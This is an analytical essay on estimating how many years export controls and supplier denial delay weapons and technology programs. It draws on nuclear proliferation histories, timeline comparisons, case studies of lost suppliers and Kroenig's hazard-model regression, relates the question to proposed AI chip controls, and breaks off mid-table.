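# Estimating how many years export controls delay weapons and technology programs

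## What a figure for years of delay claims

Export controls are government restrictions on the sale of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Since the late 1940s, governments have used them to slow rivals' work on nuclear weapons, missiles, advanced computers and, most recently, the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters usually argue that the controls gain time. Estimates of how many years they gain appear in intelligence assessments, histories of weapons programs and disputes over trade policy.

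Proposals for an international pause in training the most capable AI systems depend on the same kind of estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. A state that stayed outside and kept training would be a holdout. Under *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, members could sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. The commentary on the draft treats the equipment as the more serious export because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. A coalition with this rule would want to know how long denying chips to a holdout could delay it. Much of the evidence comes from older,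 mostly nuclear cases of supplier denial, in which the countries or firms that made a technology refused to sell it, or the means of making it, to a particular country.

### A date that nobody observes

A delay is the difference between two dates:

delay = date the program reached a milestone − date it would have reached that milestone without the denial

The milestone is the event whose delay is being measured, such as a first nuclear test or the start of mass production. Historians can often establish when it happened. The other date is counterfactual. It is when the program would have reached the milestone if suppliers had been willing to sell. Nobody can observe that date, so analysts have to estimate it, perhaps from the record of countries that did get help, an engineer's schedule of the work, or a forecast made at the time.

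Any error in the estimated date when a program would have finished without controls causes an equal error in the estimated delay. If a program took 15 years and the analyst thinks it would otherwise have taken between 8 and 13, the estimated delay is between two and seven years. That range is wide, even though the uncertainty about the counterfactual looked moderate.

A lag is the number of years by which a country trails the leader in reaching the same capability, whatever the cause, but people often quote it as if it were a delay. *Where China's AI Chip Supply Chain Stands in 2026*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, puts China's manufacture of logic chips three to five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the field. A four-year lag would equal four years of delay if Chinese firms would have drawn level without export controls, but no delay if they would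 have been four years behind anyway.

A delay in years can't be calculated for an abandoned program, because the program never reaches its milestone and so leaves no date to use in the subtraction. Sokolski (1994), in *Proliferation*, describes the Condor II, a ballistic missile that a multinational project based in Argentina was developing for Egypt and Iraq. Sokolski, who had run the Pentagon office that worked to block the missile, credits the interception of parts with enabling diplomats to get Egypt and Argentina to halt the project. For a supplier, a lasting halt is better than a delay of any length, but a halt may not last, and a program that restarts has only been delayed. A study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative found that states with more nuclear capability are more likely to reverse course, partly because they could restart more cheaply later.

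Export controls can also raise a program's cost without delaying it. Ellis (2001) writes in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that traditional nonproliferation tools largely fail to reach suppliers such as North Korea, but may in some cases slow a weapons program, raise its financial or political cost, or stigmatize it. For example, a government might pay a smuggler three times the market price and still get its equipment on schedule. The extra cost delays the program only if money or skilled staff are short.

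### One invented program, several answers

Imagine a country whose scientists began a secret study of nuclear weapons in 1970. Its leader authorized a bomb in 1974. In 1977 engineers started on an enrichment plant, which concentrates the form of uranium a bomb needs, and foreign suppliers refused to sell them equipment. The country exploded its first device in 1988 and had a usable arsenal in 1991. Suppose also that similar countries with willing suppliers took eight years from start to first device and fourteen to a usable arsenal.

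| Clock starts at | Milestone | Date without denial | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret study, 1970 | First device | 1978 | 1988 | 10 years |
| Leader's decision, 1974 | First device | 1982 | 1988 | 6 years |
| Work on the plant, 1977 | First device | 1985 | 1988 | 3 years |
| Leader's decision, 1974 | Usable arsenal | 1988 | 1991 | 3 years |
| Leader's decision, 1974 | First device, but the government gives up in 1986 | 1982 | None | At least 4 years, or undefined |

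The start date matters because the analyst adds a typical duration to it to find the counterfactual date. The choice of starting event would not matter if the analyst timed the comparison countries from the same event, but secrecy makes that hard. In the codebook for their data on nuclear programs, Jo and Gartzke date a program's start to the year when the state's highest decision maker authorized it. The rule is meant to reduce guesswork, but they still warn that secret activities make the coding controversial. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complain in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that start and completion dates are ambiguous and that researchers rarely test whether their findings hold under other plausible dates.

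Even the list of programs is disputed. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans also counts 17 launched programs, but only after changing an earlier data set. He removes Argentina, which he believes never had a weapons project, and reclassifies Yugoslavia from exploring the bomb to pursuing it, on the grounds that its president ordered a project in 1974.

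As for the milestone, the invented country's arsenal came only three years late because by 1988 the country had its own plants and could produce quickly. In real cases the choice of milestone can move the date by more than a decade. American intelligence agencies judged in November 1993 that North Korea had a better than even chance of already possessing one or two weapons. *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (Hymans 2010) explains that this judgment rested on the plutonium the country had supposedly accumulated. North Korea's first test, in 2006, probably yielded less than one kiloton, and Hymans dates its first minimally successful test to 2009. The earliest and latest candidate dates for the same event are therefore 16 years apart. A country may also test a weapon before it has a usable force. After its 1998 tests, India needed at least another year of work before it could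 credibly claim one.

Some states deliberately stop short of building a weapon. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) define a threshold state as one that could have a nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. They think India was probably at that threshold from its "peaceful" explosion in 1974 until it decided, in the late 1980s or early 1990s, to manufacture weapons. Counting those years as delay caused by export controls would attribute India's own restraint to foreign suppliers.

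Programs that never finish are the hardest to include in an estimate of delay. An analyst could leave out the country in the last row of the table, record that it was already four years late when it quit, or count the bomb as prevented. Leaving it out biases an average towards the programs that went well. In Hymans's timelines, the seven projects launched before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average, while only three of the ten launched from 1970 onwards did, in about 17 years on average. That second average covers South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29), but excludes Libya, which gave up after 33 years. Hazard models, which estimate the chance of success in each year among programs still running, can use Libya's 33 years without a finishing date. They do not show whether Libya would have got a bomb with willing suppliers, and some programs fail even when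 suppliers deny them nothing.

### Other reasons for a late program

Even when a program's start and end dates are known exactly, it may have been slow for reasons unrelated to suppliers. Hymans thinks bad management caused most of the slowdown in nuclear weapons programs since 1970. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) gives an example from Iraq, which was building gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The engineer privately thought it would take two years but said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

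Hymans argues that export controls and inspections became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after programs had begun to slow. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole increase from seven years to 17 to suppliers. The argument is weaker for any one country, because a single refusal can delay a program long before a system of controls exists. Pakistan, for instance, had to abandon its attempt to produce plutonium when outside help ended. Mismanagement can also make denial by other countries more likely. By Hymans's account, Kamel's black-market buying was so blatant that it alerted foreign governments.

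A country with low industrial capacity may lose little when suppliers refuse to sell it equipment, because it could not have used the equipment anyway. Libya bought everything in the catalog of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market. When international inspectors gained access after the program ended in 2003, they found much of what Libya had bought still in its packing crates.

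Weak demand is harder to separate from the effect of controls. A leader who does not much want the weapon will spend less on it and tolerate more delay, which an outsider may attribute to controls. Hymans replies that the causation often runs the other way, with leaders losing interest once a program is going badly. He also points to France, which tested a bomb less than six years after deciding to build one, even though several prime ministers tried to set the decision aside. The French case shows that a half-hearted government can move quickly, but not that weak demand never slows a program.

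Sanctions, here meaning penalties meant to change a government's or firm's conduct, tend to come from the same governments as export controls, often in the same years. Sokolski credits American missile sanctions with leading South Africa to reconsider and finally drop its space launch vehicle. Dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of sanctions on such a decision from the effect of a shortage of controlled parts.

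Military attacks and sabotage can also delay programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and in 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm damaged nuclear equipment in Iran. But attacks do not always delay a program. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center describes Israel's 1981 strike on the Osiraq reactor as the trigger for a far more determined Iraqi effort to get the bomb, and Hymans agrees. They disagree about how far that effort got. The Belfer article describes Iraq as on the threshold of a weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it, while Hymans describes a program that had spent $1 billion over ten years without making any weapons-grade uranium. If the Belfer article is right, the war accounts for most of Iraq's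 failure after 1991. If Hymans is right, the program was already failing, and an analyst who attributes many years of delay to either the war or export controls overestimates their effect.

### Leakage and production at home

Suppliers rarely deny everything. Leakage is the arrival of denied goods or knowledge through smuggling, theft, stockpiles, or sellers who never joined the controls. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, describes the use of third parties and shell companies to hide a shipment's final destination. A figure for delay therefore measures the effect of denial as suppliers enforced it, including any leakage, and an estimate from a case with heavy leakage is weak evidence of how much delay a tight embargo would cause.

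An export control can delay a program even if some goods get through. The buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller, may get only small quantities, and may have no spare parts or technical service. One discovered purchase can also expose the whole program.

Export controls matter less if a country can make the controlled item itself. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help. Kemp also studied past centrifuge programs and found, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, that existing policies would not have stopped them. Policies that cannot stop a program may still slow it, so the finding allows for some delay, but only a short one where the technology is old and simple.

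Refusal may even help a country build its domestic industry faster, because local manufacturers gain customers who can no longer buy abroad. Goswami expects American controls on chips to have this effect in China. In July 2026 the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, in *Inclusive governance takes center stage*, reported Chinese production of immersion DUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light, with five planned for 2026 and around 20 for 2027. If controls brought those machines forward, the same policy has delayed competitive advanced chips and hastened domestic lithography. That too is a counterfactual claim, since China might have built the machines just as soon without the controls.

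### The control regimes and the verdict of 1994

Three groups of supplier states recur in the historical evidence. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It sought to preserve the West's technological lead by limiting sales of advanced dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on the history site Bunk, recounts that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began as the London Club after India's 1974 nuclear test and set voluntary guidelines for sensitive nuclear exports. In 1992 the group's members extended their controls to dual-use goods and agreed not to undercut one another's export refusals. The Missile Technology Control Regime began as an informal agreement among governments to control goods useful for making missiles. Each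 government interprets the rules for itself. In the early 1990s, for example, Russia, which had promised to follow the rules without being a member, planned to sell India rocket motors that it considered civilian, though the United States thought the rules forbade the sale.

In May 1994, just after CoCom closed, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reviewed what such controls achieve in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). It concluded that they were unlikely to stop a determined country in the long run but could give other policies important time to work. The agency also judged their benefits hard to measure. It reasoned that weapons of mass destruction would be cheaper and quicker to get if everything needed for them were freely on sale, but asked "how much cheaper and how much shorter" the process would be.

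It said that the effect depends on how sophisticated the weapon is, how industrialized the buyer is, how widely available the dual-use goods are, how many suppliers cooperate and how well each enforces its own rules. By these standards, controls had their best chance against nuclear weapons, since material for a bomb is difficult and costly to produce. They had little chance against biological weapons, because food and drug companies all over the world use the same basic equipment.

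## Timelines of programs with and without foreign help

The simplest way to estimate how much longer it takes to build a bomb without willing suppliers is to compare countries that had foreign help with countries that did not. An analyst counts the years from the start of each program to its first weapon, finds the average for each group, and treats the difference as the delay caused by denying help.

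Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, lists twelve countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. He defines this as cases where another state helped a country design or build a bomb, supplied it with a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses used reactor fuel to separate plutonium. Help with research reactors or power stations does not count. He included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

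Three of the twelve had a bomb by 2000. China tested a bomb in 1964, six years after the Soviet Union began helping it in 1958. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967, eight years after French help began in 1959. Pakistan needed 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. The average is ten years. Another passage in the same article says French help began in 1958, which would make the Israeli figure nine years.

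Countries without help have no matching figure because they have no date on which help began. A fair comparison has to start from an event that every program shares. Hymans counts from the decision to pursue a bomb until the first successful test or, in rare cases, until untested weapons entered service. The table below lists his timelines for all 17 programs alongside Kroenig's dates of first assistance. Each outcome year is the start year plus the duration on Hymans's chart, so some may be off by a year.

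| Country | Start | Outcome | Years | First sensitive assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Weapon, 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Weapon, 1949 | 4 | None |
| Britain | 1946 | Weapon, 1952 | 6 | None |
| France | 1954 | Weapon, 1960 | 6 | None |
| China | 1955 | Weapon, 1964 | 9 | 1958, Soviet Union |
| Israel | 1958 | Weapon, 1973 | 15 | 1959, France |
| India | 1964 | Test device, 1974 | 10 | None |
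| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned, 2003 | 33 | 1997, Pakistan |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned, 1978 | 8 | None |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapon, 1990 | 18 | 1974, France, then China |
| South Africa | 1974 | Weapon, 1979 | 5 | None |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned, 1987 | 13 | None |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned, 1990 | 12 | 1979, Germany |
| North Korea | 1980 | Weapon, 2009 | 29 | 1997, Pakistan |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned, 1991 | 9 | 1976, Italy |
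| Iran | 1985 | Undecided in 2011 | 26 | 1984, China and Pakistan |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned, 2007 | 6 | None |

Researchers disagree about when even the successful programs produced their first weapons. Hymans's figure of 15 years for Israel implies a first weapon in about 1973, six years later than Kroenig's date.

### Why the assisted programs look slow

By this common measure, the three countries that received sensitive assistance and had a bomb by 2000 (China, Israel and Pakistan) took 14 years on average. The six that had one by then without such assistance took less than six. Adding North Korea, which Pakistan began to help in 1997, raises the assisted average to about 18 years. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that foreign help slows a program by eight years or more, which is implausible.

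Comparing the two groups' timelines makes foreign help appear to slow programs down, because the countries that needed help least also finished fastest. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had heavy industry and many physicists, and they took less than five years on average. China and Pakistan, which received help, were far poorer. The difference in timelines therefore reflects the countries' existing capabilities as well as the effect of foreign help.

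Suppliers also choose whom to help, and *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) argues that they give sensitive assistance mostly to countries with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has good reason to hurry, so this choice should make foreign help appear to speed up programs more than it does. The two biases have opposite effects, and the size of either cannot be determined from the averages.

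Israel and Egypt offer an imperfect comparison of nuclear programs with and without foreign help. In 1958, according to Kroenig, Israel had only an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French tests. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help from the 1960s onwards, but both refused, and Egypt never got a bomb. Hymans does not list Egypt among the countries that committed themselves to building one, so weaker demand may explain part of the difference. Kroenig also lists French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980, so Egypt was not entirely without help.

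The fast programs were less isolated than the table's "none" suggests. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) points out that the United States worked with Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union had German scientists and captured German equipment, spies inside the American project and centrifuge technology from Sweden. Most of this help falls outside Kroenig's definition, which covers transfers that a supplier state chose to make. The Soviet program's four years therefore don't show how long a country working alone under a tight embargo would take.

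### Moving the dates and counting the failures

Changing the programs' start and end dates narrows the gap between assisted and unassisted countries, but the assisted programs still look slower. Hymans starts the Soviet program in 1945 and the British one in 1946, but the Soviet government had restarted atomic research in 1942, and Britain had set up its secret bomb project, Tube Alloys, in 1941. Using the earlier dates lengthens the Soviet program from four years to seven and the British one from six to eleven, which raises the average for the six unassisted countries from 5.7 years to seven. Ending Israel's program in 1967 lowers the average for the assisted countries, China, Israel and Pakistan, from 14 years to 12. With both changes, the gap is five years.

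Failed programs matter more, since averages of completed programs exclude them. One way to include them is to divide the total years that a group of programs ran by the number of programs that produced a bomb. A failed program adds years but no bomb. The table below does this for the 17 programs, using Hymans's durations and Kroenig's dates of help.

| Calculation | With sensitive assistance | Without it |
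|---|---|---|
| Average years to a bomb, successes only | 18 | 6 |
| Program-years per bomb, failures included | 38 | 10 |
| The same, with help counted only from the year it began | 25 | 19 |
| The same, leaving out the United States, Soviet Union, Britain and France | 25 | 47 |

Including the failures makes the assisted group look even worse, partly because the second row counts all of a program's years as assisted if it ever received help. Libya's program ran for 27 years before Pakistan's help arrived, and North Korea's ran for 17. Counting the years before help arrived as unassisted removes most of the gap. Also excluding the four countries with the strongest industries reverses it, so that programs with help produced a bomb for every 25 years of work and programs without help one for every 47. Kroenig's regression, which adjusts for industrial capacity and other differences between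 countries, also links help to a higher chance of getting the bomb.

These figures can support the claim that foreign help speeds up a program, but the 22-year gap between 25 and 47 is not a reliable estimate of how many years it saves. The 47 rests on only two bombs, India's and South Africa's, and nearly half of the years behind it come from Libya and North Korea. India's place in the group without help is also doubtful, because Kroenig counts help with building a reprocessing plant, and Gheorghe reports that American firms played a key role in setting up India's first one. Moving India to the other group would change the last row from 25 years with help and 47 without to 22 with and 83 without.

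### Did programs slow down because of politics or suppliers?

An analyst could compare periods instead of sorting countries by the help they received. Suppliers sold nuclear technology fairly freely before the mid-1970s and more cautiously afterwards, so longer programs in the later period might show the effect of that caution. On Hymans's chart, successful programs begun before 1970 took an average of 7.6 years, and later ones took 17.3.

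Much of that increase depends on two disputed dates. Hymans ends India's program with the 1974 test, which India called peaceful, but Gheorghe notes that some researchers, including Bleek, do not count India as a nuclear weapon state from that year. Counting the program as ending with India's 1998 tests would lengthen it from ten years to 34 and raise the early average to 11. Counting North Korea's program as ending in 1993, when the United States judged that the country probably had a weapon, would shorten it from 29 years to 13 and lower the later average to 12. Together the two changes nearly erase the slowdown, but it is hard to defend applying a strict standard to India and a lenient one to North Korea.

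The fall in the success rate, from seven of seven early programs to three of ten later ones, is more robust. The early programs took about eight program-years per bomb, and the later ones took 53. Redating India and North Korea changes these figures only to 11 and 48.

People who expected technology to spread easily found this surprising. Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, formerly of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote in 2009 that a well-industrialized and determined society could build a bomb in under three years. An analyst who used three years as the counterfactual for a 17-year program would credit export controls with 14 years of delay. Hymans objects that such an estimate leaves out bad management, by which he mainly means political interference in scientific work.

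Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the first four nuclear powers finished quickly in large part because their scientists and engineers controlled their own work, even in the Soviet Union. He distinguishes "legal-rational" states, where institutions restrain leaders from overruling officials on technical questions, from "neopatrimonial" states, where a dominant leader holds power and officials expect him to interfere. Most of the early programs were in states closer to the legal-rational kind, and most of the later ones were in states closer to the neopatrimonial kind. A neopatrimonial leader who badly wants a bomb may damage the program more than an indifferent one would, because he interferes more.

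Hymans also rejects several rival explanations. Money does not explain the pattern, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than the countries that succeeded. Inexperience does not explain it either, since most of the countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun when nuclear energy was new to everyone. He also doubts that the choice of bomb material matters much, because of the countries that succeeded after the United States, six did so first with plutonium and three with enriched uranium.

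Iraq is his main example of failure. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of his book, the project was making slow progress in the 1980s until Hussein Kamel took over in 1987 and abruptly replaced its main enrichment method with gas centrifuges. Reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) accept that bad management slowed programs but question how much it explains. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Saddam Hussein left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they still made little progress. Kampani gives more weight to Iraq's weak industry and shortage of trained people, and asks why the same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

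Those objections matter for estimates of delay because a foreign supplier can make up for weak industry and scarce skills. If Kampani is right about Iraq, generous suppliers might have saved it years, but if Hymans is right, they would have saved it much less time. In his reply to the reviewers, Hymans argues that well-managed projects gain a great deal from foreign help, while badly managed ones gain far less and may even end up worse off. Denying the same help could then delay one country by several years and another hardly at all, so an average taken from past programs would be a poor estimate for either.

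Supporters of a supply-side explanation reply that suppliers also stopped competing after 1970. Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. In the first period, the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to each other to cooperate in restraining sellers, so buyers could play one seller against another. India, for example, let American officials worry about a Soviet offer and told Britain enough about its talks with France to get a better British offer. By 1956 it had a British research reactor design and a Canadian reactor on order, with American heavy water to run it. It later obtained American reprocessing technology and produced its first plutonium in 1964. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the two superpowers helped organize the sellers into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe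 believes that many of the twelve countries then seeking a bomb, or the ability to build one quickly, would probably have succeeded without the group.

The timelines can't settle this argument because the two explanations predict almost the same dates. Every program begun before 1970 had finished by the end of 1974, before the suppliers' cartel formed. Every program begun later, except South Korea's, did most or all of its work after the cartel formed. The countries that started later also tended to have weaker institutions.

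The two explanations predict different outcomes for a few programs. South Africa had strong institutions by Hymans's measure and succeeded in five years despite the cartel, which supports his explanation. The Soviet Union and China had domineering leaders and succeeded quickly before suppliers organized, which supports Gheorghe's. Hymans answers that both countries shielded their nuclear scientists from the interference common elsewhere in the system. If so, a country's institutions are a less reliable basis for forecasts, because outsiders may not learn until much later whether its scientists had such protection.

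Hymans's best argument that suppliers were not the main cause of long timelines is still that export controls were weak before the 1990s. Western intelligence services and international inspectors did not know the scale of Iraq's project until after the 1991 war. But even weak controls could slow programs by pushing them into secrecy. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes states that openly rush to build a bomb from those that hide their work, those that keep the option open without a final commitment, and those that rely on a powerful ally's protection. A government that hides its work may accept a slower schedule to avoid discovery. Its long timeline is then partly its own choice, which may itself be partly a response to controls.

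### Programs that lost a supplier

A stronger design follows one program that loses its supplier partway. The country has the same scientists, factories and leaders just before and just after the break, so the comparison no longer mistakes a country's own strength for the effect of foreign help. Hymans argues that a counterfactual is credible only if it requires a "minimal rewrite" of events, and imagining that the supplier stayed can require less rewriting than imagining a different history for the whole country.

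The design has another advantage, which is that it sets a ceiling on the answer. A program that had not reached its milestone when the supplier left would not have reached it any earlier if the supplier had stayed. Therefore:

delay from the break ≤ date of the milestone − date of the break

| Program | Supplier left | Milestone | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb | United States, 1946 | First test, 1952 | 6 years |
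| Chinese bomb | Soviet Union, 1960 | First test, 1964 | 4 years |
| Second Rajasthan reactor, India | Canada, 1974 | First power to the grid, 1980 | 6 years |
| Indian cryogenic rocket engine | Russia, 1993 | First successful flight, 2014 | 21 years |

If work remained when foreign help ended, the true delay must be shorter than the ceiling, because that work would have taken time even with help. The ceiling also covers only the loss of help that was still to come. A country that had already received most of what it needed may lose little time, and its record would then understate the effect of refusing help from the beginning.

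**Britain.** British scientists had worked on the wartime American bomb, and their government expected the partnership to continue. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information even with wartime allies. British ministers did not authorize a bomb until January 1947, so there was no schedule for the cutoff to disrupt. Britain tested its first device in October 1952.

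The American wartime program, which took three years at enormous expense, offers a rough benchmark. If full access to American knowledge had let Britain match that pace from 1946, Britain would have tested in 1949, so the Act would have delayed its first test by three years. That estimate is high, because information alone would not have built the reactors that made Britain's plutonium, and a country recovering from war could not spend as much as the United States had. British scientists also came home with much of what they had learned. These facts are consistent with a delay of between zero and three years, and the timeline does not narrow that range further.

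Gheorghe writes that the Act also greatly restricted what Britain and Canada could tell foreign governments about nuclear technology. These restrictions opened a market for France, which was not bound by the Act and signed a nuclear agreement with India in 1951.

Kroenig recounts that between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and reprocessing plants at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. The Soviet Union then withdrew its help. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after launching its program and, according to Hymans, three years ahead of its original target.

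Measured against the target, the delay was minus three years, which is implausible. Hymans does not say whether Chinese planners set the target before or after the Soviet withdrawal. If they set it afterwards, it already allowed for the loss of help, so beating it doesn't show how much delay the loss caused. If they set it earlier, they may have been cautious. The upper limit of four years is more informative. The true delay is probably well below that, because the Chinese still had to finish the Lanzhou plant and design a bomb.

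Several other things changed at about the same time. The break came during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's forced industrialization campaign, which took money and food from everything else. The program's head, General Nie Rongzhen, helped offset this by putting expertise above political loyalty and protecting his scientists. The roundtable by McAllister and colleagues includes Hymans's account of a struggle between Mao's faction and a more orderly one around President Liu Shaoqi. The bomb project made its best progress when Liu's side was stronger. A counterfactual in which Soviet engineers stayed would have to change more than their presence, because it would also need a friendlier relationship between the two governments, and that might have changed how urgently Mao wanted his own bomb.

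China's schedule also had less slack than its early finish suggests. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the upheaval sent leading scientists in other projects to work on farms. Hymans thinks that a program still unfinished by then would probably have stayed unfinished until the decade of turmoil ended. If he is right, a further three-year setback could have become a delay of more than ten years. Engineers can estimate how long it takes to replace a missing part, but their estimates would not include the crises that a small delay can push a program into.

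Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The suspension came too late to delay that first device, but it could still delay electricity generation. Canadian engineers had designed two power reactors in Rajasthan, and only the first was running when they left.

The first reactor is an unusually good guide to how long the second should have taken, because the two shared a site and a design. The first took about seven years from the start of construction in 1965 to grid connection in 1972. The second took more than twelve years, from 1968 to 1980. At the first reactor's pace, it would have delivered power in 1975, which implies a delay of five years, close to the ceiling of six.

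Some of those years may have had other causes. Indian firms were making a larger share of the parts for the second reactor and needed time to learn how. India was also short of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs, because its heavy water plants were running late. Canada's departure made the shortage worse but did not cause all of it. A similar reactor near Madras, which India had planned to build largely by itself, also took about twelve years, from 1971 to 1983. This suggests that Indian-built reactors took about twelve years in this period, though the comparison is imperfect because the Madras project faced the same shortages after 1974. Five years is a reasonable estimate of the second Rajasthan reactor's delay, but Canada's decision alone probably accounts for less than that.

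**India's cryogenic engine.** India wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, to lift heavy communications satellites. In 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos for engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the sale broke the missile control rules and imposed sanctions in 1992. Russia gave way in 1993 and agreed to sell finished engines but not the technology.

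The estimated delay depends heavily on the milestone used. India had hoped to fly its new rocket in the mid-1990s and first flew it in 2001, with a Russian-built engine. That flight was about five or six years late, although rockets often run late even without export controls. India took much longer to build a working engine of its own. It began the project in 1994, lost the first rocket to carry the engine in 2010, and flew one successfully in January 2014, 21 years after the break.

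An earlier transfer gives some idea of how quickly India might have mastered the cryogenic engine with Russian instruction. In 1974 France agreed to share the technology of its Viking rocket engine, which burns fuels that are easier to handle. India successfully tested its own version in 1985, 11 years after the agreement, and first flew it in 1993, 19 years after the agreement. If the cryogenic transfer had also taken 19 years from the 1991 contract, an Indian-made engine would have flown in 2010, which implies a delay of four years. If it had taken only 11 years, the engine would have flown in 2002, which implies a delay of 12 years.

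Even the lower figure may include delays from causes other than the refusal. In 1994 police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. India's 1998 nuclear tests brought new American sanctions on its space agency. The finished Russian engines also made the problem less urgent, because India could use them to launch satellites while its own engine was still failing on the ground. Goswami cites India's space program to support the idea that a denied country's own solutions can eventually outperform the established ones, but this could be true even if India lost many years on the way.

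## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance and supplier controls

Unlike a comparison of timelines, a regression can use data from the years of programs that failed or never finished, and it can compare countries with similar wealth, industry and enemies. Kroenig used a regression to study sensitive nuclear assistance and found that such help raised the risk of a country acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%. The article does not convert this change in risk into years. The conversion needs further assumptions, which affect the answer as much as the regression does.

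### How the comparison works

Kroenig's data contain one row, or country-year, for each country in each year from 1945 to 2000. Each row shows whether the country acquired a bomb that year and whether it had ever received sensitive assistance. It also gives the country's income per person, trade and level of democracy. The row also shows whether the country had a lasting rival, whether it had a defense pact with a nuclear-armed state, and whether it both made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

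The data cover 5,901 country-years from 156 countries but only nine acquisitions, three of them by countries that had received sensitive assistance (China, Israel and Pakistan). By the dates in Kroenig's list, the twelve recipients spent roughly 200 country-years without a bomb after first receiving help, so their three acquisitions amount to about one per 65 country-years. The other six acquisitions came in the remaining 5,700 or so country-years, or about one per 950. The recipients' rate was about 14 times as high, but this comparison is crude because it includes dozens of countries that had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

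To adjust for such differences, Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical research for studying how long patients survive. It has this form:

yearly risk of acquisition = baseline risk × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its income or whether it has received assistance, and each b is a coefficient that the analyst estimates from the data. For a yes-or-no characteristic, exp(b) is the hazard ratio, which is how many times as likely the event is in a given year for countries with the characteristic as for otherwise similar countries without it.

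For each acquisition, the model compares the new nuclear power with the countries that still had no bomb. Suppose 20 countries remain, two of them with foreign help, and one of those two gets the bomb. If help made no difference, the chance that an assisted country would be next was 2 in 20, or 10%. If help multiplied the risk by eight, the chance was 16 in 34, or 47%. The estimated hazard ratios are the ones that make the whole sequence of acquisitions most probable. Because only the order of events matters, the analyst doesn't have to estimate the baseline risk. This makes the method flexible, but it also means the published coefficients contain no information about how long a program takes.

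Kroenig permanently classifies a country as assisted from the year it first received help. China was still classified as assisted when it tested a bomb in 1964, although the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help by then. This suits a study of what help achieves, since a plant or a trained engineer remains useful after the supplier leaves. It is less suitable for a study of supplier denial, because a cutoff does not change a country's classification and the regression therefore cannot detect its effect. The classification also does not distinguish unassisted countries that suppliers refused from those that never asked.

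The coding also does not account for how much help a country received. Japan, which received French help with reprocessing in 1971, is in the same group as Pakistan, which received reprocessing and enrichment technology and a bomb design.

### How large the effect is and how firm

The table gives Kroenig's coefficients for assistance, with the hazard ratios and 95% intervals calculated from them. A 711% rise in the hazard equals a hazard ratio of 8.1.

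| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
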